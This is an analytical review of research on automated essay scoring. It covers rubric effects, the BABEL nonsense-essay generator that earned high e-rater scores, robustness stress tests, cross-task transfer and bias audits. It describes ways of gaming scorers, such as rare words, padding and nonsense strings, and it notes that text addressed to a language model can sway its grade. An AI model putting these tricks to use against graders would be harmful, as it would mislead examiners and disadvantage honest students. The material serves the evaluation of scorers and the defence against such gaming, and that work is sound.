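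Human raters can also show a halo effect, in which one impression influences every trait score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with human raters on the same scoring tasks and found that no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the human raters. The researchers consider the question still open.

Scores also depend on whether the researcher requests the traits together or separately. When Huynh and colleagues requested all the traits at once, Llama's τ for language on Prompt 4 was 0.57. When they requested each trait separately, it was 0.63. The essays and the criterion were the same, so the other criteria in the request must have affected the scores.

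### What changes when the rubric changes

If a language model follows the rubric, a different rubric should produce different scores. Kucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0, once with the full rubric and once with only an instruction to rate essays from 1 to 6. The rubric raised QWK from 0.533 to 0.601. The model was too harsh by an average of 0.39 points without the rubric and 0.05 points with it.

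Most or all of this gain seems to come from better use of the scale. Applying Uto's breakdown of QWK to the published averages gives a correlation of about 0.62 without the rubric and 0.61 with it. This rough estimate suggests that the rubric helped the model place its grades on the scale but did little to change how it ranked the essays.

On essays by English learners, the full rubric lowered Llama's QWK for cohesion from 0.566 to 0.412. The same calculation helps to explain the drop, because the estimated correlation stays at about 0.59 while the model becomes almost half a point harsher. Kucia and colleagues suggest instead that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. On grammar, QWK was only 0.20 with the short instruction, the correlation was about 0.50, and the model was one point too harsh. The raters may have made allowances for learners that nobody asked the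 model to make.

Graded examples had a clearer effect on how models ranked essays. Cutting the examples from the full set to three lowered GPT-4o's τ with the overall human scores from 0.44 to 0.39 on Prompt 1, but raised it slightly on Prompt 6, from 0.63 to 0.64. Huynh and colleagues note that the examples for Prompts 1 and 4 came with explanations of their scores, while those for Prompt 6 did not.

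Their comparison also tests, by accident, whether the model follows the rubric. The ASAP rubric for Prompt 1 includes audience, which ASAP++ leaves out, while ASAP++ includes conventions, which ASAP raters are told not to consider. Someone who followed both rubrics should therefore sometimes rank the essays differently under each. Yet GPT-4o's overall scores and trait scores ranked the essays very similarly, with a τ of up to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the human scores. Huynh and colleagues interpret this as a consistent understanding of essay quality, but the model could equally be applying its own standard whichever rubric it receives. The human figure is an imperfect benchmark because different people gave the two sets of scores.

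### Explanations and the black box

Language models can also explain their scores, but the explanations may not show which criteria the models used, because an explanation can be accurate about the essay without describing how the model reached the score. Rangel and Davalos asked models for a score followed by a one-sentence rationale. A language model writes its output in order, so the rationale could not have influenced the score unless the model had reasoned about the essay beforehand, as some did.

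Other designs tie the score more closely to the rubric. RMTS, which did well on the Prompt 7 stories, bases its scores partly on written justifications. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that must explain why each trait score is not one level higher or lower, and must not give every trait the same score unless those explanations support it. This makes the output easier for a teacher to check, but the model could still choose a score first and find reasons afterwards. A controlled edit can test for this. If an explanation attributes a 3 to weak evidence, substituting better evidence of the same length should raise the score.

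In *The black box of AI assessment*, Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon argue that AI models reward the same qualities in writing as people do. Both work for No More Marking, which sells assessments in which people and AI models compare pairs of texts and choose the better one. Two people agree on about 85 per cent of comparisons of creative writing, and a model agrees with a person on 82 to 83 per cent. The models' scores also rise with the children's age along the expected curve, and correlate from one session to the next about as well as human scores do. Christodoulou has pointed out that we may not be able to see how human markers reach their judgements either.

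The agreement is impressive, but a machine that measured only length could achieve some of it. If length and quality correlated at 0.70, as on ASAP, and both followed a bell curve, choosing the longer of two texts would match about 75 per cent of judgements. The AI judges do better than that, so they are probably not just measuring length. The growth curve is weaker evidence, since older children also tend to write more.

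Other results suggest that people and models grade on different qualities. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading systems, tested on more than 750 undergraduate essays, matched the human degree classification only about half the time. The researchers concluded that the systems rewarded style over substance. Substance probably counts for more in a university essay than in a child's story, so both findings can be right.

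Christodoulou also reads the essays whose human and AI scores differ most. She reports that the usual cause is that a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. This review can catch many errors, but if people and the AI both score long essays too highly, their scores for a padded essay will be similar and she won't review it.

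## Can writing that no human would reward earn a high machine score?

ASAP is unsuitable for answering this question because its students wrote for human readers and had no reason to fill their essays with rare words to raise a machine score. The organisers also removed responses that the raters could not score. In the remaining essays, length and rich vocabulary usually accompany decent ideas. Researchers therefore have to write long essays with rich vocabulary but no ideas to find out how a scorer grades them.

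### The BABEL essays

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program whose essays earn high machine scores, though no human would reward them. Perelman and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard wrote the program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), in four weekly meetings in 2014. It takes one to three keywords and produces about 500 words of formal but meaningless prose. One essay on theatre and money includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

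That essay received the top score from e-rater, the ETS engine. BABEL essays also got high scores from the three other engines the team could access: Vantage's My Access, LightSide, and EASE, an open-source scorer that had placed third in the ASAP contest. Pearson had refused Perelman access to its engine.

The detailed results come from a paid practice site for the GRE, where e-rater alone graded the essays from 1 to 6. Perelman's page *BABEL Generator* lists each essay's length and score. All 38 scored essays got at least a 4, and the average was 5.3.

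| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 550 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550–899 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 900–999 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

The team made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random, so most of the essays that scored 6 also had their paragraphs in no sensible order. The site's automatic comments on BABEL essays included "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". The site scored every essay except one, which was over the word limit at 1,071 words.

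None of this would have worked on the real GRE, where a trained rater also reads every essay. If the rater and e-rater disagree, a second rater's score replaces e-rater's. The experiment is evidence about what e-rater measures, and so about what could happen if an exam removed the human rater.

### The reply from ETS

In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They generated more than 106,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from a graduate admission test, a test for trainee teachers and a test of English. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version gave many more 3s on three of the five tasks, but scores on the other two hardly changed.

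They then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from real ones with similar e-rater scores. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, according to their table of results. (Their abstract gives 76, which covers only one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given 89 of those 90 a score of 1 or judged them unscorable. In high-stakes exams ETS usually sends flagged essays to a person, so the flag does almost no harm to honest students.

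Perfect accuracy was easy to achieve because BABEL's vocabulary is so unusual. On e-rater's measure of how rare an essay's words are, the BABEL essays and the real ones did not overlap. The classifier can therefore succeed by recognising BABEL's word choice, without detecting that the essays are meaningless. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test of how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. It separated nearly all the BABEL essays from the real ones on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth, where students summarise and compare two sources. They acknowledge that an essay with some nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to catch.

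Perelman replied that the flag solves a problem that does not exist, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. He had built BABEL to show that students could raise their scores by memorising rare words and writing at length, and the flag would not catch students who did this. He added that the scores ETS had published for the flagged essays confirmed that meaning was irrelevant to e-rater.

Perelman is right that flagging BABEL essays doesn't fix the scoring. But BABEL doesn't prove his claim about students, because its essays are far more extreme than anything a person would write under time pressure. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that is closer to what a student might do. Researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score did not change for 80 to 90 per cent of the essays. Perelman objects that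 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Neither experiment covers the most realistic case, a student of ordinary ability who learns a word list and writes as much as possible.

### Stress tests on ASAP

E-rater combines features that people designed, so neural scorers may not share its weaknesses. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues tested EASE and four neural scorers on altered versions of 2,600 ASAP responses. They added song lyrics, Wikipedia sentences, false statements or repeats of the student's own sentences. They also deleted lines, introduced grammatical errors and shuffled sentences. The additions and deletions changed an essay's length by up to 25 per cent.

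EASE gave about 82 per cent of the altered responses a higher score than the originals, while the network by Taghipour and Ng did so for only about 7 per cent. Added material typically lowered the network's score for a response by 27 per cent of the score range. A third design, which compares each essay with stored examples of every grade, raised about half the scores and lowered the rest. False statements raised scores about half the time with both that scorer and EASE. Across the scorers, relevant additions had much the same effect as irrelevant ones.

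Kabra and colleagues conclude that no published model withstands these edits, which overstates the weakness of Taghipour and Ng's network. But even that network gave middling scores to BABEL essays written for the ASAP tasks. The last column below shows the average score across the eight prompts, after rescaling each prompt's average so that the lowest possible score is 0 per cent and the highest is 100 per cent.

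| Scorer | Prompt 1 (2–12) | Prompt 4 (0–3) | Prompt 8 (0–60) | Position on the scale, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow, a recurrent network that tracks coherence | 6.0 | 0.9 | 21.9 | 34% |
| Taghipour and Ng's network | 7.1 | 1.1 | 33.9 | 45% |
| EASE | 10.0 | 2.0 | 43.1 | 65% |
| Network with stored examples | 8.4 | 3.0 | 40.1 | 81% |
| BERT-based scorer | 10.8 | 2.9 | 53.0 | 92% |

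The BERT-based scorer did worst, although its designers had built it to catch two other tricks, shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays. Kabra and colleagues also retrained scorers on altered responses with suitably reduced grades, but this helped only a little.

Two hundred people also judged some of the same edits. About 92 per cent lowered the score for added song lyrics, 80 per cent for false statements and 69 per cent for shuffled sentences. This comparison makes human raters look better than they would in an exam, because the participants saw both the original and the altered version, while an exam rater sees only one and has little time to read it.

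An unchanged machine score can also be correct. If we shuffle the sentences of a Prompt 6 response about docking airships, every obstacle the student named is still there, and the reading score does not depend on organisation. The shuffling test is more informative on Prompts 1, 2, 7 and 8, where students wrote arguments and stories.

### Two opposite faults

Kumar, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found that the same scorers were both overstable (large changes to an essay barely change the score) and oversensitive (small changes move the score a lot). They traced both faults to the scorers' reliance on a few words, which largely determine the score regardless of context, even though the networks receive the words in order.

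Suppose a scorer adds half a point whenever "furthermore" occurs. Shuffling the essay doesn't lower the score, because the word is still there, and inserting the word into a poor essay raises its score without making the essay better. When Kumar and colleagues added a few words to essays, about 95 per cent of the scores changed, though that figure doesn't measure the size of the changes.

Neither fault necessarily lowers QWK, because in ordinary essays a word like "furthermore" may well accompany better writing. Even including some nonsense essays in the benchmark would barely change QWK. For example, human and machine scores on a scale from 1 to 6 might both average 3.5, with a variance of 1 and a QWK of 0.80. If one essay in every thousand deserved a 1 and got a 6 from the machine, QWK would fall only to 0.79.

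A scorer with a higher QWK can be easier to fool. In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) showed this on a companion dataset to ASAP of short answers to science and English questions. They generated 25,000 nonsense answers, some by stringing together random letters and others by shuffling the words of correct answers, and counted those that scored zero as rejected.

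| Scorer | QWK on real answers | Nonsense answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program with hand-built features | 0.67 | 77% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.77 | 53% |

The string in the title got full marks from the program with hand-built features. It looked for short sequences of letters, which helped it recognise misspelled words. The sequences "ns", "nv" and "kg" were common in correct answers to one chemistry question. The first two probably came from words like "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is a unit. The program accepted more than 90 per cent of random-letter answers to that question.

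### Newer language models

Large language models seem to avoid some of these faults. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a scorer in which GPT-5 models check an answer for specific qualities and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The 545 answers came from a test in which students explain how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel in a project team.

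| Change to the answer | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence restating the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters corrupted | 2.98 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Repetition now lowers the score, a result Walsh and Ivan contrast with a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi. In that experiment, which used a scorer built on a transformer (the type of network behind BERT), repeating an essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Padding answers with a restatement of the scenario made them 77 per cent longer but did not raise their scores.

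Off-topic answers scored lower, but still higher than they should have. When answers were paired with a different question on the same skill, only 13 per cent got the minimum score. Their average of 2.38 includes answers that were weak to begin with, so a student who memorised a strong answer about teamwork could probably expect a higher score. This would be worthwhile for a student whose own answers would score below 2.

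Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they examined one scorer on answers of about 54 words. The scorer's tolerance of misspelling is an advantage only because the test does not measure writing. On an exam that grades conventions such as spelling, a scorer that barely changed its scores when 30 per cent of the characters were corrupted would be badly overstable.

Weaker models are much easier to mislead. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), researchers kept answers the same but replaced or scrambled the questions. The average rating GPT-4.1 nano gave fell from 66 to 26 out of 100, while Mistral 7B's fell only from 62 to 58.

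Oversensitivity is harder to judge. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), swapping words for synonyms harmed a language model's grading more than typing errors did. But in two of the answers counted as wrongly rejected, the swaps had altered the meaning or broken the grammar, so the model may have been right to mark them down.

These three studies used answers to questions, not essays. A strong current model would probably recognise BABEL's prose as nonsense, but a fluent, well-organised essay with invented evidence would be a harder test. Text addressed to a language model can also sway its grade, a weakness that older scorers lacked.

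### Filters and human checks

A filter for unusual essays has to catch bad ones without rejecting too many honest ones. The BABEL flag wrongly flagged only about one real essay in 4,800, but it targets a single program's output. Ding and colleagues tried more general filters. One rejected answers made up largely of non-words, but it also rejected 3.6 per cent of real students' answers. Another rejected any answer containing words absent from the training answers, including more than half of the real ones.

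The harm depends on what happens to the stopped answers. If a person reads them, a 3.6 per cent error rate means 3,600 extra readings per 100,000 students, which is probably manageable. If the machine gives them zero, poor spellers lose marks for something the rubric may not cover. ETS has many such flags, for faults like repetition and copying the question. *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and people would score differently.

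Another defence is to accept a machine score only when the scorer's confidence is above a threshold, as *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* describes. This works for essays that are hard to grade, but an essay that tricks the scorer may not lower its confidence. Kabra and colleagues report that their scorers stayed highly confident about heavily altered responses.

Having a person read every essay, as on the GRE, is the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the trick. It also limits what a trick can gain. If padding raises e-rater's score by half a point but leaves the human score unchanged, the average of the two rises by only a quarter of a point. To save most of that labour, an exam board could have people read only the flagged essays and a random sample. The sample would not catch every cheat, but it would show whether a new trick was spreading.

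### Writing for the machine

Some evidence suggests that students prepare text with scoring in mind. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. One explanation they offered was that coaching schools there have students memorise long passages. A human rater may recognise such a passage as slightly off topic, while e-rater gives it credit for good grammar and structure.

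One of the real exam essays that the BABEL flag caught may be another example. Cahill and colleagues print an excerpt with "perusing" where a student would normally write "reading", and "conceivable" for "possible". The student may have learned a model answer in which someone had replaced ordinary words with synonyms. If so, the trick probably failed, because flagged essays tended to have very low human scores.

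Perelman expects worse effects if machines score essays alone. Teachers would have to drill students on word lists and padding. Students who could pay for coaching would learn what e-rater counts, while others would believe ETS's statement that the GRE emphasises critical thinking over grammar. He cites research on how tests in general affect teaching, but no comparison of schools before and after machine scoring.

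Students also write to a formula for human readers. Perelman cites a 1983 report about placement essays at Brooklyn College, where raters found a batch of essays that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The raters noticed the pattern because they had read the essays one after another, but a scorer that grades each essay separately cannot detect it.

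## Does agreement hold for new essay tasks and for every group of students?

In most of the ASAP experiments described so far, the scorer trained on answers to the same question that it later graded. With the usual cross-validation, as in *Rubric-Specific Approach to Automated Essay Scoring with Augmentation Training* (2023), the scorer trains on 60 per cent of a task's essays in each round. For Prompt 6, that is about 1,080 graded answers about airships. An exam that sets new questions every year has no graded answers to train on, because nobody has answered the questions yet.

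### Holding out a whole task

Researchers imitate a new question by training a scorer on seven ASAP prompts, testing it on the eighth, and repeating until every prompt has served as the test. *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (2020), *Towards Prompt Generalization* (2025) and *Activations as Features* (2025) all use this design. The scorer has to rely on signs of quality that most tasks share, such as correct grammar or varied vocabulary, because it can't learn what earns credit on the test prompt. When Prompt 6 is the test, for example, it can't learn that "flammable" earns credit there.

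This test is harder than what a scorer would face on most exams. With Prompt 8 held out, only one of the seven training tasks is to write a story, whereas a new exam question is usually argumentative, like the one it replaces, and graded with the same rubric.

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) reports a test closer to that situation. The test used 20,626 argumentative essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of writing by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays covered 12 tasks and were all graded on a scale from 1 to 6. Five scorers trained on essays from the task they were to grade, and four trained only on essays from the other 11 tasks. The table shows six of the nine scorers.

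| Scorer | Training essays | Mean QWK | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first three layers | Same task | 0.811 | 0.750–0.866 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Same task | 0.789 | 0.708–0.855 |
| Hand-built features, full set | Same task | 0.733 | 0.557–0.823 |
| Hand-built features, general ones only | Other tasks | 0.744 | 0.557–0.835 |
| Similar network, given parts of speech instead of words | Other tasks | 0.680 | 0.524–0.809 |
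| Two-stage network | Other tasks | 0.450 | 0.090–0.732 |

The two networks with similar designs give the best estimate of how much agreement a neural scorer loses on a new task, about 0.11. The scorer with hand-built features lost none, probably because grammar and readability matter in much the same way on every task and it trained on essays from 11 tasks. The two-stage network did worst. Its first stage picks out the essays on the new task that look very good or very bad, and its second stage trains on those guesses, including the wrong ones.

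Yang and colleagues conclude that simple scorers are the better choice for new tasks. However, they did not test BERT on new tasks, so the results don't show that pretrained networks transfer badly. The variation between tasks may matter more to an exam board than the averages. The scorer with general features reached 0.835 on one task and 0.557 on another, and without human scores the board could not tell which result to expect on its own task.

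### Language models on new questions

Large language models need fewer graded essays for training, so a new question should affect them less. Gayed (2026) tested this in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* with Gemma 3, a Google model with downloadable weights. Gayed had fine-tuned the model on 480 essays from two questions in the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. The model then graded 12,100 essays on eight other TOEFL questions. QWK stayed between 0.677 and 0.730 and was hardly higher on questions whose topics resembled those of the training questions.

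The same model design had reached 0.828 on its training questions, but with half-point scores. The public TOEFL essays have only three score bands, and merging score levels tends to lower QWK. Gayed also cites two GPT models that Liu, Lu and Qi fine-tuned on 3,192 essays from the eight questions themselves. These are a better comparison because they were scored on the same three bands, where they reached 0.81. The new questions therefore lowered QWK by at most about 0.11, and part of that gap probably comes from the smaller training set. All ten questions asked whether the writer agreed with a statement, so the experiment shows transfer between topics but not between kinds of writing.

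S-GRADES, the March 2026 benchmark by Seuti and Ray Choudhury, covers more kinds of writing, with six datasets of essays and eight of mostly shorter answers. The three language models it tested averaged a QWK of only 0.42 to 0.43 on the essay sets, but they reached 0.94 to 0.95 on ASAP with five graded examples.

Those ASAP figures are too high to compare with others in this field. Uto estimates that even a perfect scorer would average only about 0.93, because the human grades contain errors. The figures are probably so high because Seuti and Ray Choudhury calculated one QWK across all eight prompts without converting the scores to a common scale.

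Suppose half the essays come from a task scored from 0 to 3, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The other half come from a task scored from 0 to 60, with a mean of 37 and a variance of 36. A machine gives every essay the mean score for its task. Its QWK is 0 on each task. For the two tasks together, its mean squared error is 18.5 and the error from shuffling is 631, so its QWK is 1 − 18.5/631 = 0.97, even though it uses no information about an essay except which task it came from.

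ASAP 2.0, the 2025 successor by Crossley and colleagues, avoids this problem because its tasks share one scale. Its test essays also have public scores, so researchers can compare scorers on the same test. In S-GRADES, GPT-4o mini was nearly perfect on the original ASAP but did clearly worse on ASAP 2.0.

Seuti and Ray Choudhury also replaced the five ASAP examples with five from another dataset, ASAP 2.0, much as an exam might use last year's graded essays. QWK on ASAP fell by 5 per cent for GPT-4o mini, rose by 9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell by 96 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Llama may have copied the scale of the borrowed examples, which would make its scores badly wrong on a task scored out of 60. The experiment used a single draw of examples, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

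Agreement also varies from place to place with stronger models. *AI in University Assessment*, OpRaise's full report on the Cambridge-led study of undergraduate essays, compares human marks with the combined marks of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash at three British universities. QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan, although all the essays were for psychology degrees. The causes could include the assignments, the students or the markers. OpRaise advises each university to test a system on its own essays before using it.

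### What each new question costs

*Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (Tate, Steiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that older scorers typically needed hundreds of graded essays on each question. ASAP is similar, since the usual 60 per cent training share gives a scorer about 430 to 1,080 essays per question. Gayed's model needed 240 essays for each of its two training questions and none for the next eight.

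But someone still has to check the scores on a new question, even if the scorer needs no new training. To estimate accuracy against true scores, Loukina and colleagues advise using at least 500 essays with two human scores each, which means at least 1,000 readings. That minimum is 2 per cent of the work of reading every essay once in a state with 50,000 students, but it is more work than reading every essay once in a district with 800.

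An exam board could save money by checking only some of its new questions. Gayed's narrow range supports this for questions of one type, but Yang and colleagues' wide ranges are evidence against it. A commercial language model can also change between exams. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite research in which GPT-4's reliability fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days, so a check made last year may no longer apply, even to the same question.

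### Measuring a gap between groups

A scorer can do well on a new question overall and still give some students the wrong grade. Nobody could test this on the 2012 data, because *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring* (2023) describes the essays as coming "without personal information". *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) cites evidence that the linguistic features of essays differ with the writer's gender and first language. A scorer can respond to those features without any other information about the student, so leaving out personal information does not make it neutral.

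PERSUADE 2.0 made such tests possible because it includes the writer's gender and ethnicity for its 25,996 essays. For 20,759 of them, it also records whether the student was eligible for federal assistance, according to *Content vs. Form* (2026).

The basic measure, d, is the standardised mean difference that Texas uses to check for leniency, calculated separately for each group. It is the group's mean machine score minus its mean human score, divided by the standard deviation. A negative d means the machine scores the group lower than the raters do.

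Suppose 1,000 students write an essay scored from 1 to 6, and 100 of them are English learners. In both groups, human and machine scores have a variance of 1, and the two groups have the same average human score. Among the other 900 students, the machine gives 10 per cent of essays a point too many and 10 per cent a point too few. Among the English learners, it gives half the essays a point too few and matches the raters on the rest.

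| Students | Mean difference | Mean squared difference | d | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other students (900) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| English learners (100) | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.78 |
| Everyone (1,000) | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The English learners lose half a point on average, but this lowers the overall QWK only from 0.90 to 0.89, and the overall d is well within Texas's limit of 0.15. But if 30 of the English learners have a human score exactly at the pass mark, and the machine scores half of them a point lower, 15 students fail who would have passed.

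### What the audits found

Researchers made such comparisons long before language models. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 paper by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali as evidence that machines could agree well with people in high-stakes tests while concerns about equity remained. The gap between groups can be large. ETS found that e-rater favoured GRE essays from mainland China by more than half a point.

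Yang and colleagues checked their nine scorers for gaps by gender, ethnicity, disability, English learner status and economic status. Gaps by economic status were the most common, but their extent varied even between scorers with almost the same QWK. In a scorer that used hand-built features (QWK 0.733), economic status explained a significant share of the variation in errors on two of the 12 tasks. In the recurrent network SkipFlow (QWK 0.739), it did so on ten, explaining 2 to 11 per cent of the variation. SkipFlow's average error differed in size by about 0.3 points between richer and poorer students, but the paper is unclear about which group had the larger errors.

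BERT, the most accurate scorer, had no significant gap on that measure. Among students with the same human score, economic status explained 1.5 to 2.6 per cent of the variation in BERT's errors on three tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that scorers trained on the task they grade tend to be more biased than those trained on other tasks. On two of their three main measures, that result depends entirely on SkipFlow.

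Tate and colleagues studied English learners. They gave GPT-3.5 a rubric but no graded essays, and calculated a weighted kappa that, unlike QWK, does not square the differences between scores.

| Essays | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| History essays, two human raters | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| History essays, human and GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| PERSUADE essays, human and GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

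The human raters agreed with each other equally well on English learners and other students, while the model agreed less well with them on English learners. But the history sample had only 65 English learners and the other sample had 84, so each gap is about the size of its standard error. English learners' scores were also closer together, which tends to lower kappa. On the PERSUADE essays, the model matched the human score exactly for 49 per cent of English learners and 41 per cent of other students.

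The model scored English learners higher than the raters did, by an average of 0.15 points on the history essays and 0.08 on the PERSUADE essays. Any harm would therefore come from less accurate individual scores rather than a lower average. Tate and colleagues found no clear harm to the group, but still advised against using the model for high-stakes grades. When they tried GPT-4 on the combined samples in 2024, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for other students but only from 0.36 to 0.37 for English learners. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

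### Are language models too generous?

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported on a study by Kay and colleagues in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays. The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. The table shows how far each model's average was above or below the human average.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
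|---|---|---|
| Rubric, separate chats | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Rubric, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Rubric and some human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Rubric, some human marks and feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The headline fits seven of the eight averages, though the +1.2 could be due to chance. But the models do not seem to be consistently generous. GPT-5.1 went from too harsh to too generous when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. On ASAP 2.0, Kucia and colleagues found Llama 3.1 too harsh, especially without the rubric.

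The models' tendency to avoid very high and very low marks was more consistent. An essay that a person marked at 50 would get about 66 from the models on average, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. Some narrowing is expected because only one person marked each essay. An unusually high mark is probably partly luck, and a second person would also tend to give the essay less. But this can't explain why a 30-point difference almost disappeared. OpRaise found a milder form of this pattern in newer models, whose marks were 47 to 82 per cent as spread out as human marks.

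This narrowing can look like favouritism towards a group. Suppose one group averages 55 and another 75, and a machine moves every essay's score halfway to 65. The weaker group's average rises to 60 and the stronger group's falls to 70, even though the machine treats equally good essays from both groups alike.

### First languages and the TOEFL

One way to avoid that confusion is to compare students who received the same human score, as Gayed did for writers from 11 first-language groups. Within each of the three TOEFL bands, Gemma scored essays by speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It moved 51 per cent of the first group's low-band essays up to the middle band, compared with 34 per cent of the second group's. This difference was not visible in overall agreement, which was 76.5 per cent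 for German speakers and 79.1 per cent for Japanese speakers.

Gayed offers two explanations. The model may be responding to features of a first language that the rubric does not cover, or the bands may be too coarse. For example, the high band covers scores from 4 to 5. If German speakers in that band mostly deserve a 5 and Japanese speakers a 4, an accurate scorer should give the German speakers higher scores.

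Errors in the human scores would have a similar effect. Suppose two groups have average true scores of 3 and 4, and a rater's reliability within each group is 0.7. Among essays that the rater scored 3, the average true score is 3.0 in the first group but 4 + 0.7 × (3 − 4) = 3.3 in the second. A scorer that gave every essay its true score would therefore seem to favour the stronger group by 0.3 points.

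Gayed's figures fit these innocent explanations well. The model appeared more generous within bands to groups whose essays human raters more often placed in the high band, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 languages. The model's group averages also stayed close to the human ones. Gayed's accuracy figures imply that the model's average for German speakers was at most 0.06 of a band above the human average, and that the two averages for Japanese speakers were equally close.

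Bias remains possible, because a model could give higher scores for features that are common in the stronger groups. Gayed also cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored German speakers too high (d = +0.29). That figure compares whole-group averages, so the clustering of strong writers within a band is a less convincing explanation for it.

### Deciding which scores are wrong

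A gap between machine and human scores for a group does not show which scores are right. The machine's scores are wrong if they penalise something the rubric excludes, such as grammar on Prompt 1. If adding only the missing articles ("a", "an" and "the") to English learners' letters raises their machine scores, the machine has been marking those students down for grammar.

The raters may be at fault for a gap between human and machine scores if they reacted to something other than the quality of the writing. Tate and colleagues cite research showing that handwriting and a writer's English proficiency can bias human scores. If raters mark down untidy handwriting and the machine receives typed copies, students with untidy handwriting may get higher scores from the machine, and that gap would come from the raters' bias. Raters may also deliberately make allowances for English learners, in which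 case the exam board has to decide whether its rubric permits them.

To help determine whether the machine or the original raters are wrong, a new panel can rescore typed essays from both groups, with several raters per essay and no access to the earlier scores. If the panel's averages match one set of earlier scores, the other set is probably wrong. The panel should also rescore essays from groups where the machine and the original raters agree, because a machine trained on biased scores can reproduce the bias.

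## What would justify using a machine score in place of a human one?

Testing specialists ask whether evidence supports a particular use of a scoring program's scores, not whether the program itself is valid, and the answer can differ between uses. Suppose a machine's random errors typically put an essay half a point above or below its true score. When a state averages the scores of 50,000 students, these errors nearly cancel, and the average is off by only about 0.002 points. They don't cancel for an individual student, who might deserve a 4 and receive a 3. If the machine instead gave every essay half a point too many, the state average would be half a point too high, but a ranking of scholarship applicants would not change.

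### From a letter to a decision

Michael Kane, an American testing theorist, proposed in 1992 that developers justify a use of scores by stating every claim it relies on and defending each one. The result is a validity argument. Take a student who writes the Prompt 1 letter about computers, at a school that uses the score to decide who needs a remedial writing course. The argument has four links:

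1. The letter deserves an 8 on the scale from 2 to 12.
2. The student would average about 8 over many similar tasks.
3. A student with that average can write persuasively outside the test, for instance in coursework.
4. Such a student does not need the remedial course.

Agreement on ASAP is relevant only to the first link. It suggests that the machine would give the letter about the same score as the raters did, which supports the claim to the extent that the raters were right.

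Even a perfect score for one letter is weak support for the second link. Bennett and Zhang's chapter in Drasgow collects evidence on this from the GRE. In one experiment, 470 people each wrote two essays giving their opinion on an issue. Two raters' scores for the same essay correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, but scores for the same person's two essays correlated at only 0.55. The two essays had different time limits and amounts of advance notice, which may explain part of the drop. In another experiment with more similar conditions, scores for two issue essays correlated at 0.62.

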